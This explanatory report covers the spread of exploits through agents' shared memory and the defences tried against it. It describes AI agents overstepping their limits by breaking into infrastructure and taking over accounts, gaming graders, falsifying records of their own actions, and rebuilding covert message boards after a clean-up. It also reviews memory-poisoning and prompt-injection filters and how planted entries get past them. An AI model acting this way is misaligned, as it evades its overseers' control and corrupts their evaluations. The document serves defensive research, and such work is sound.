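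The board's return doesn't prove that the weights caused it. With tens of thousands of agents running, at least one was likely to think of the idea even if each had only a tiny chance. Training may have raised each agent's chance and brought the board back sooner, but a model without that training might have reinvented it too. Running an older model in the same environment would help settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report such a test.

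Emptying the store could have worked only if the agents had depended on its contents, but within a day of losing their old messages they were writing new ones in a different place. The people in charge of the clean-up were dealing with a break-in and an outage, not trying to shut down the board.

After 20 July, OpenAI went much further than its first clean-up, which had dealt only with the store. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created, and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also shut down the family of research models, restricted access to their weights, and stopped training the model responsible and others derived from it.

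### How OpenAI and the investigators read it

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. OpenAI also stresses that the evaluations ran without its product safeguards. In later tests, agents using the products' instructions and surrounding software were sometimes less than a hundredth as likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

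The point about safeguards is fairly convincing, although the tests were preliminary and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The claim of rarity is harder to accept, because the conditions and behaviour that led to the attack were not rare, even if an attack on this scale may well be. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't ensure that every training task is solvable, and it found that infrastructure probing and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during training. Its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create several kinds of improvised message board since at least May.

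OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in its companion post, despite the incident's rarity. One of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The joint investigation puts more weight than OpenAI's technical report on what the agents achieved together. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked their own tasks to gain information for the rest. The technical report emphasizes the agents' attempts to find solutions online, while the investigators conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. In their sample of 100 agents, about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the grader and about 30 were looking for solutions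 or earlier transcripts, though the investigators caution that these motives were often hard to tell apart.

The investigators offer no independent view on how the behaviour arose in training, which is the question that matters most for a fix. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded training, OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Almost all of their data came from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before the clean-up. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

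Within that scope, the investigators' evidence is unusually complete. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and linked 99 of them to agents in their set of transcripts. But they had far more material than they could read in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the incident, it made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. When the agents reasoned about this, they focused on the automated grader. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people, but they might have missed more skilful attempts.

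OpenAI had access to the training records, but it was investigating its own conduct, and its account of the early months appears to be incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed the use of one user's login that day. Researchers who reviewed the new evidence said the probing appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described, but they found no sign that it led to a breach. The probing took place one day after the first note appeared on the board, in the period the outside investigation did not cover.

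## What has been tried to stop the spread

A company could keep exploits from spreading through shared memory by not giving its agents any, but it would lose the memory's benefits. The best measurements of that loss come from GitHub, whose Copilot agents share facts about each code repository. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports trials with developers doing their ordinary work. The developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it did not. For the code review agent, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with the memory and 75% without.

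Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for each). But GitHub was testing its own product, and a merge shows only that a developer accepted a change, not that it was sound. The trials also compared memory with no memory, so some of the gain may come from agents rereading their own notes rather than from sharing. Even so, the proportion of changes that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%. SE-Agent's notes were similarly useful, raising its share of solved problems from 46% to 60%. Few teams would give up gains of this size to avoid an exploit they have never seen, so most defences let agents share and try to catch bad entries.

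### Checking an entry before saving it

The most direct defence is to check that a success was real before saving it. Hu and colleagues' strict checker can do this for programming puzzles, but they used it to audit their results rather than to filter what entered a store. Their estimates of $R$ still give some idea of how well it might work as a filter, because the two Gemini models produced no confirmed hacks after reading only solutions that had passed the checker.

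Such a check requires the right answers. A team without them could at least protect some tests from tampering by keeping them where the agent can't read or change them.

Another approach is to judge an entry by its provenance. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, so that a store can later give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or quarantine them. They did not test this, but Torres and colleagues built a filter, AM-Sentry, that takes the source into account. In its middle setting, a language model gives each candidate entry four scores from 0 to 1:

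- $o$ for its origin, from 1 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source;
- $r$ for how reliable the information is;
- $t$ for its type, with 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0 for a plain fact;
- $u$ for how useful it is likely to be.

The filter then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o),$$

and saves the entry only if the usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

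Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, and a small change in wording can get a planted entry past the filter. An instruction from an untrusted email has a $V$ of 0.8, so the filter rejects it. When the same email describes the same action as a workflow, $V$ is 0.56, and the filter admits the entry if it looks useful enough. This may partly explain why the middle setting still admitted at least 70% of the planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

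The filter's strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, it admitted an average of 15% of planted entries, compared with about 98% without a filter. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%. Another project's filter, which judged entries only on usefulness, admitted 84%.

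Neither setting was designed for exploits that agents discover themselves, and the origin scores don't include one for an agent's own work. If the filter gave that work the same score as the user's input, agent A's advice to skip slow tests would have a $V$ of 0. If it scored the source as unknown, $V$ would be 0.7 and the filter would reject the advice, along with every other workflow the agent had learned. Checking provenance can keep strangers' text out of a store, but it reveals little about whether a trusted agent's method was sound.

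### Removing what should not travel

A filter can also rewrite an entry instead of rejecting it. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues tested this against contamination between users. Before the system saved an interaction, a language model removed personal preferences, local definitions and working habits, and kept the request, the facts and the steps of the solution. If the model could not safely separate what to remove from what to keep, the system saved nothing.

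The table shows how often an earlier user's convention changed the outcome of a later task, before and after the researchers added the sanitiser.

| Type of convention | Slack | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83% → 0% | 89% → 63% | 59% → 28% |
| Transformation | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 69% → 47% |
| Procedural | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 44% → 41% |
| Overall | 57% → 6% | 71% → 33% | 60% → 41% |

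The sanitiser worked well on Slack messages, which contained only text. On the two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, it cleaned the written description but left the convention in the saved code. The effect of this depended on how heavily the agent relied on the code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries combine at least three of them, so the agent copied old solutions more often there than on eICU.

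Yang and colleagues think a code filter could find a rounding rule, because the rule sits in a single function call. A procedural convention affects the order of the steps and the structure of the whole program, so removing one line would not get rid of it. Exploits probably vary in the same way. A marker that skips a test is easy to find and delete, but a program built around the expected answers would have to be rewritten.

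The sanitiser also left many of the remaining errors hard to notice. On eICU, 84% of the remaining failures were wrong answers, down from 98%, and in the rest the agent gave no answer. The researchers measured contamination but not how much useful material the rewriting removed.

### Filters made for prompt injection

Many teams already use filters to screen incoming text for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on MPBench, their benchmark for memory poisoning.

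| Filter | Poisoned inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor was clearly the best, but it still missed about a third of the attacks, even though it uses a 70-billion-parameter model. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.67%, but its false alarm rate also rose, to 5.33%. CommandSans caught 61% of attacks, and its false alarm rate fell sharply to 8.67%. PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than before and raised slightly more false alarms.

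PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or other obvious patterns, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information, such as false facts, invented records of past successes and planted procedures. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini on their own attacks, it detected 85% of those worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

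A lesson that an agent wrote after cheating on a test would usually be one of the hard cases. These filters look for text meant to take control of the agent, and such a lesson may contain none. It contains no orders to an unsuspecting reader, and it describes a method that did pass the test.

Saving less is a simpler defence, and Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may store. The drawback is that saving more freely, which made HERMES easier to poison than OpenClaw, is also meant to help it with long tasks.

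### Checking an entry when an agent reads it

Any filter that checks entries when they are saved will miss some bad ones, so AM-Sentry adds a second stage in which a model checks each retrieved entry before the agent sees it. The model drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, give instructions but don't come from a trusted source, or make outside claims that nobody can verify.

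With the strictest saving rule and this screen together, attacks changed the agent's behaviour in less than 12% of cases on average with three of the models and in 20% with Llama, compared with an average of about 60% across all four models without a defence. The agents lost little usefulness. In the configurations that lost any, the score for how well answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04. Llama lost more because it often blocked legitimate entries. However, the test was fairly gentle, because the attackers did not know about the defence and the researchers measured usefulness on a simulated week of office work.

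A much easier measure is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide independently from the current context. When Shao and colleagues added this instruction, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4% in the cases where misleading records encouraged agents to chase a high score. The same kind of instruction raised the rate at which SE-Agent refused requests for malicious software from 54.4% to 66.9% and reduced successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%.

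The two-sentence instruction worked well for its length, but it recovered little more than a quarter of the refusals that SE-Agent had lost. It tells the agent to think critically but gives it no new evidence. In the medical case, an agent would still see a record in which emergency referrals nearly always failed, and would have to work out for itself why the record was misleading.

When a GitHub Copilot agent saves a fact about a repository, it also cites the lines of code that support it. For example, a memory might state that a version number must be the same in three files, and cite the line in each file. GitHub instructs later agents to open those lines in the current version of the code before using the memory. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the code still supports the memory and the memory is useful, the agent should save it again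 with a new date.

GitHub tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries, though it gives no counts. The check takes only a few reads of the code and added no significant delay. In another test, GitHub gave the memory an unusually large share of lessons from abandoned work, and the memory still raised code review precision by 3% and recall by 4%.

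These planted memories were false, but many memories of exploits are accurate. Suppose agent A had saved the fact that the project skips its slow tests on the server, and had cited the lines where it had marked the tests as slow. If the company had rejected A's change, a later agent would not find those lines and would discard the memory. If the company had merged the change, the citation would be correct and the memory would pass the check. Copilot's check can confirm that the code matches the description, but someone still has to judge whether the code should be that way.

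### Reviewing what the agent produces

A review can stop the result from spreading further after an agent copies an exploit. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in their experiments with written plans, in which the Qwen source gave coders instructions for cheating.

In self-review, the coder had to check before submitting whether its solution worked for any valid input or only exploited the grader, and rewrite it if necessary. The prompt did not mention any particular trick. Every coder tested cheated less often with this step, but most still produced some confirmed hacks. Self-review also requires another full response for every attempt.

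A separate verifier gave stronger protection. The researchers told another model to act as a senior engineer and accept or reject a teammate's solution. Verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers let more through when the prompt also said that all the automated tests had passed. With that information, verifiers generally accepted hacks from proprietary models more often than hacks from open-weight models. Hu and colleagues don't establish why, but stronger coding models may disguise their hacks better.

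The hack had corrupted the grade, so showing the grade to the verifier let the exploit influence its own review. Teams that use a verifier could easily withhold the grade from it.

The researchers also tried sending the verifier's objections back to the planner and coder, which could then try again. They used thirteen models in each role and allowed up to four rejections per problem. Every verifier reduced the share of problems that ended with a hacked solution, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. However, even these verifiers rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed by hand were genuine.

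### How good a verifier has to be

Those mistaken rejections affect the spread of an exploit as well as the amount of useful work. Suppose a verifier reviews every passing solution before the next agent can read it. It accepts a share $a_H$ of the confirmed hacks and a share $a_N$ of the other passing solutions. Applying these rates to the earlier formula for a small share of exploits gives

$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{a_H\,k\,\theta_1\,x_t}{a_N\,u_0} = R\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}\,x_t.$$

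The verifier therefore turns growth into decline if

$$\frac{a_H}{a_N} < \frac{1}{R}.$$

For Gemini-3.1-Pro on hard tasks with justified exploits, the estimate of $R$ was 3.40, so the verifier would have to accept hacks less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing solutions. At the top of the confidence interval, where $R$ is 6.34, the limit would be about 16%.

Tightening a review helps only if it removes a larger proportion of the hacks than of other solutions. A verifier that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of other solutions would bring the factor down from 3.40 to 0.76, and the exploit would fade. If a stricter verifier accepted the same 20% of hacks but only 50% of other solutions, the factor would be 1.36 and the exploit would keep growing, because the verifier would reject more of the honest solutions that dilute the hacks.

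The condition assumes that the verifier's two acceptance rates do not depend on what the coder has read, and that agents respond to reviewed solutions as they do to unreviewed ones. The first assumption may fail in a long chain. A later hack that copies an excuse the verifier has already accepted is more likely to pass, so $a_H$ could rise over time. Hu and colleagues give a version of the formula in which the acceptance rates depend on the number of hacks the coder has read. But they tested verifiers only in the experiments with plans, so whether a verifier would make an exploit die out along a chain remains untested.

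### Skills and tools from outside

The main check on a marketplace skill usually happens at installation, when a scanner examines its files. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) repackaged 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what they did, and more than 90% got past each of the eight scanners tested. On a separate set of real malicious skills, a lighter disguise cut the best rule-based scanner's detection rate from 99% to 10%.

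Ji and colleagues built a tool that tests a skill by running it in a sandbox, regardless of how the skill looks. The tool monitors which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and what it sends over the network. It also marks sensitive data so that it can recognise, for example, a password that the agent reads in one place and sends out from another. If the skill produces new instructions as it runs, the tool passes them to the agent so that a multi-stage attack can run to the end.

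One test caught 97% of the attacks in a benchmark of 150 malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones. It caught 87% of real malicious skills, and disguising them made little difference. According to Help Net Security, the test takes about two and a half minutes per skill, several times longer than a scan. At that rate, one machine would need roughly four months to test the 68,000 skills listed on ClawHub in July 2026, though a marketplace could divide the work among many machines.

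False alarms might be a bigger problem than the time. If 1% of 10,000 skills were malicious, a tool with these rates would catch 87 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong, and someone would have to sort through them.

The tool can also detect only what happens during the test. It missed real malicious skills mainly because the agent ignored the harmful instruction, so the sandbox recorded nothing. A skill that changes after the test, as the copies of Paperclip did, would need testing again. Advice to skip slow tests would probably pass every time because an agent that follows it steals nothing and contacts no one.

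Agents that turn public code into tools could do some of the checking themselves. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 test cases, and asked agents to turn each project into a reusable tool. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. Telling it to assess the project's safety first and refuse if necessary raised the rate to 69.0%. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 2.70% to 68.5%. So the models could detect much of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unprompted. Both models still failed to refuse about three in ten malicious projects, and the instruction might also lead agents to refuse some safe ones.

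Shao and colleagues propose scanning each agent-written tool before it enters the library and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it. They have not tested this, but the second check could catch the many cases in their earlier experiment where an agent misused a tool that was itself sound.

### Smaller stores and expiry dates

A bad entry can do less damage if fewer agents read it. Copilot can create a fact about a repository only while working for someone who is allowed to change it, and agents can use the fact only in that repository. Personal preferences stay with the user. Under these rules, agent A's lesson about the invoicing tests could not have reached agent B if the delivery software was in a different repository.

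Separate stores for each user would also prevent the contamination that Yang and colleagues studied, because one user's habits would never enter another's memory. But every division also keeps out useful lessons. Exploits can still spread among agents inside the same division, who may be the most likely to meet the same faulty test. A division also works only if the agents have nowhere else to write. OpenAI's agents, for example, made a shared memory out of folder names in a repository intended for software packages.

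Expiry dates limit how long an entry can last. GitHub (2026) announced in *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* that memories would expire after 28 days. GitHub's documentation describes a less strict rule, under which Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days and may restart the 28-day period whenever an agent validates and uses one.

Deleting entries that go unused for 28 days is a sensible way to remove stale facts, but it favours whatever agents use most. If agents used an entry at random times, once a week on average, and each use restarted the 28-day count, the entry would last about a year on average. If they used it once every four weeks on average, it would last about seven weeks. A popular exploit could therefore outlive a sound but rarely needed warning against it. A fixed limit that use could not extend would remove both, but agents would then have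 to rediscover everything worth keeping.

### Deleting an entry and what came from it

Deleting a bad entry is easy once somebody has found it, but finding its copies is hard. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues traced copies of their planted instruction by comparing the store before and after each session and using a language model to check whether an entry repeated the instruction exactly, restated it or kept only a fragment. A clean-up could use the same method if the people doing it knew what to look for and the model recognised paraphrases.

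A more systematic method would record, for every new entry, which older entries the agent had in its context while producing it. An operator could then delete a bad entry and every later entry that traces back to it. MemoryDojo's results suggest that this would often delete too much. With the memory system A-MEM, the search returned the planted instruction in 90% of later tasks. Deleting the records of those tasks would remove nearly all later experience, even though the agent had not followed the instruction in about three-quarters of them. A reasonable compromise might be to quarantine these records and restore the ones that a reviewer finds harmless. No published work appears to have tested either method for cleaning a store.

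Summaries make tracing harder because they combine material from several sessions. If a model merges A's advice about slow tests with nine good tips, an operator has to edit the summary or delete the good tips along with the bad one. If the store keeps earlier versions, the operator can go back to the one from before the merge and rebuild the summary without the bad source.

Deleting a script from the store does not remove copies made elsewhere, such as a shortcut an agent has put into a company's software or a skill a user has installed on another computer. Somebody has to find and repair each copy.

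### When training has absorbed the exploit

If a company trains a model on successful work that relied on an exploit, there is no entry to delete, because the effect is spread across the model's weights and mixed with everything else it learned. The company can return to a copy from before the training, if it kept one, but will lose any later improvements. Otherwise, it has to train the model further and hope that the new behaviour replaces the old.

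The closest available evidence on how well repairing a model works comes from Shao and colleagues, who tried it on Absolute-Zero-7B-Base. The model had improved itself by inventing coding tasks and solving them, and its responses to harmful requests had become less safe. A short round of safety training raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The tasks it had trained on contained nothing explicitly harmful, so there were no obvious bad examples to filter out beforehand. However, this was a general loss of safety in one small model. A narrow exploit might be easier to train away, and more extensive training might have worked better.

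Editing a store is much cheaper than retraining. An edit takes effect at the next retrieval, and people can read what they are changing and undo mistakes. But it affects only that store, while retraining changes every new instance of the model, whichever store it reads. Neither can replace the other. OpenAI's first clean-up erased the agents' messages without changing the model, and a new message board appeared soon afterward.

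If a company is still training on its agents' output when it discovers an exploit in their memory, it should probably pause that training before deleting entries, because the deletion can wait a day and the training may be much harder to reverse.
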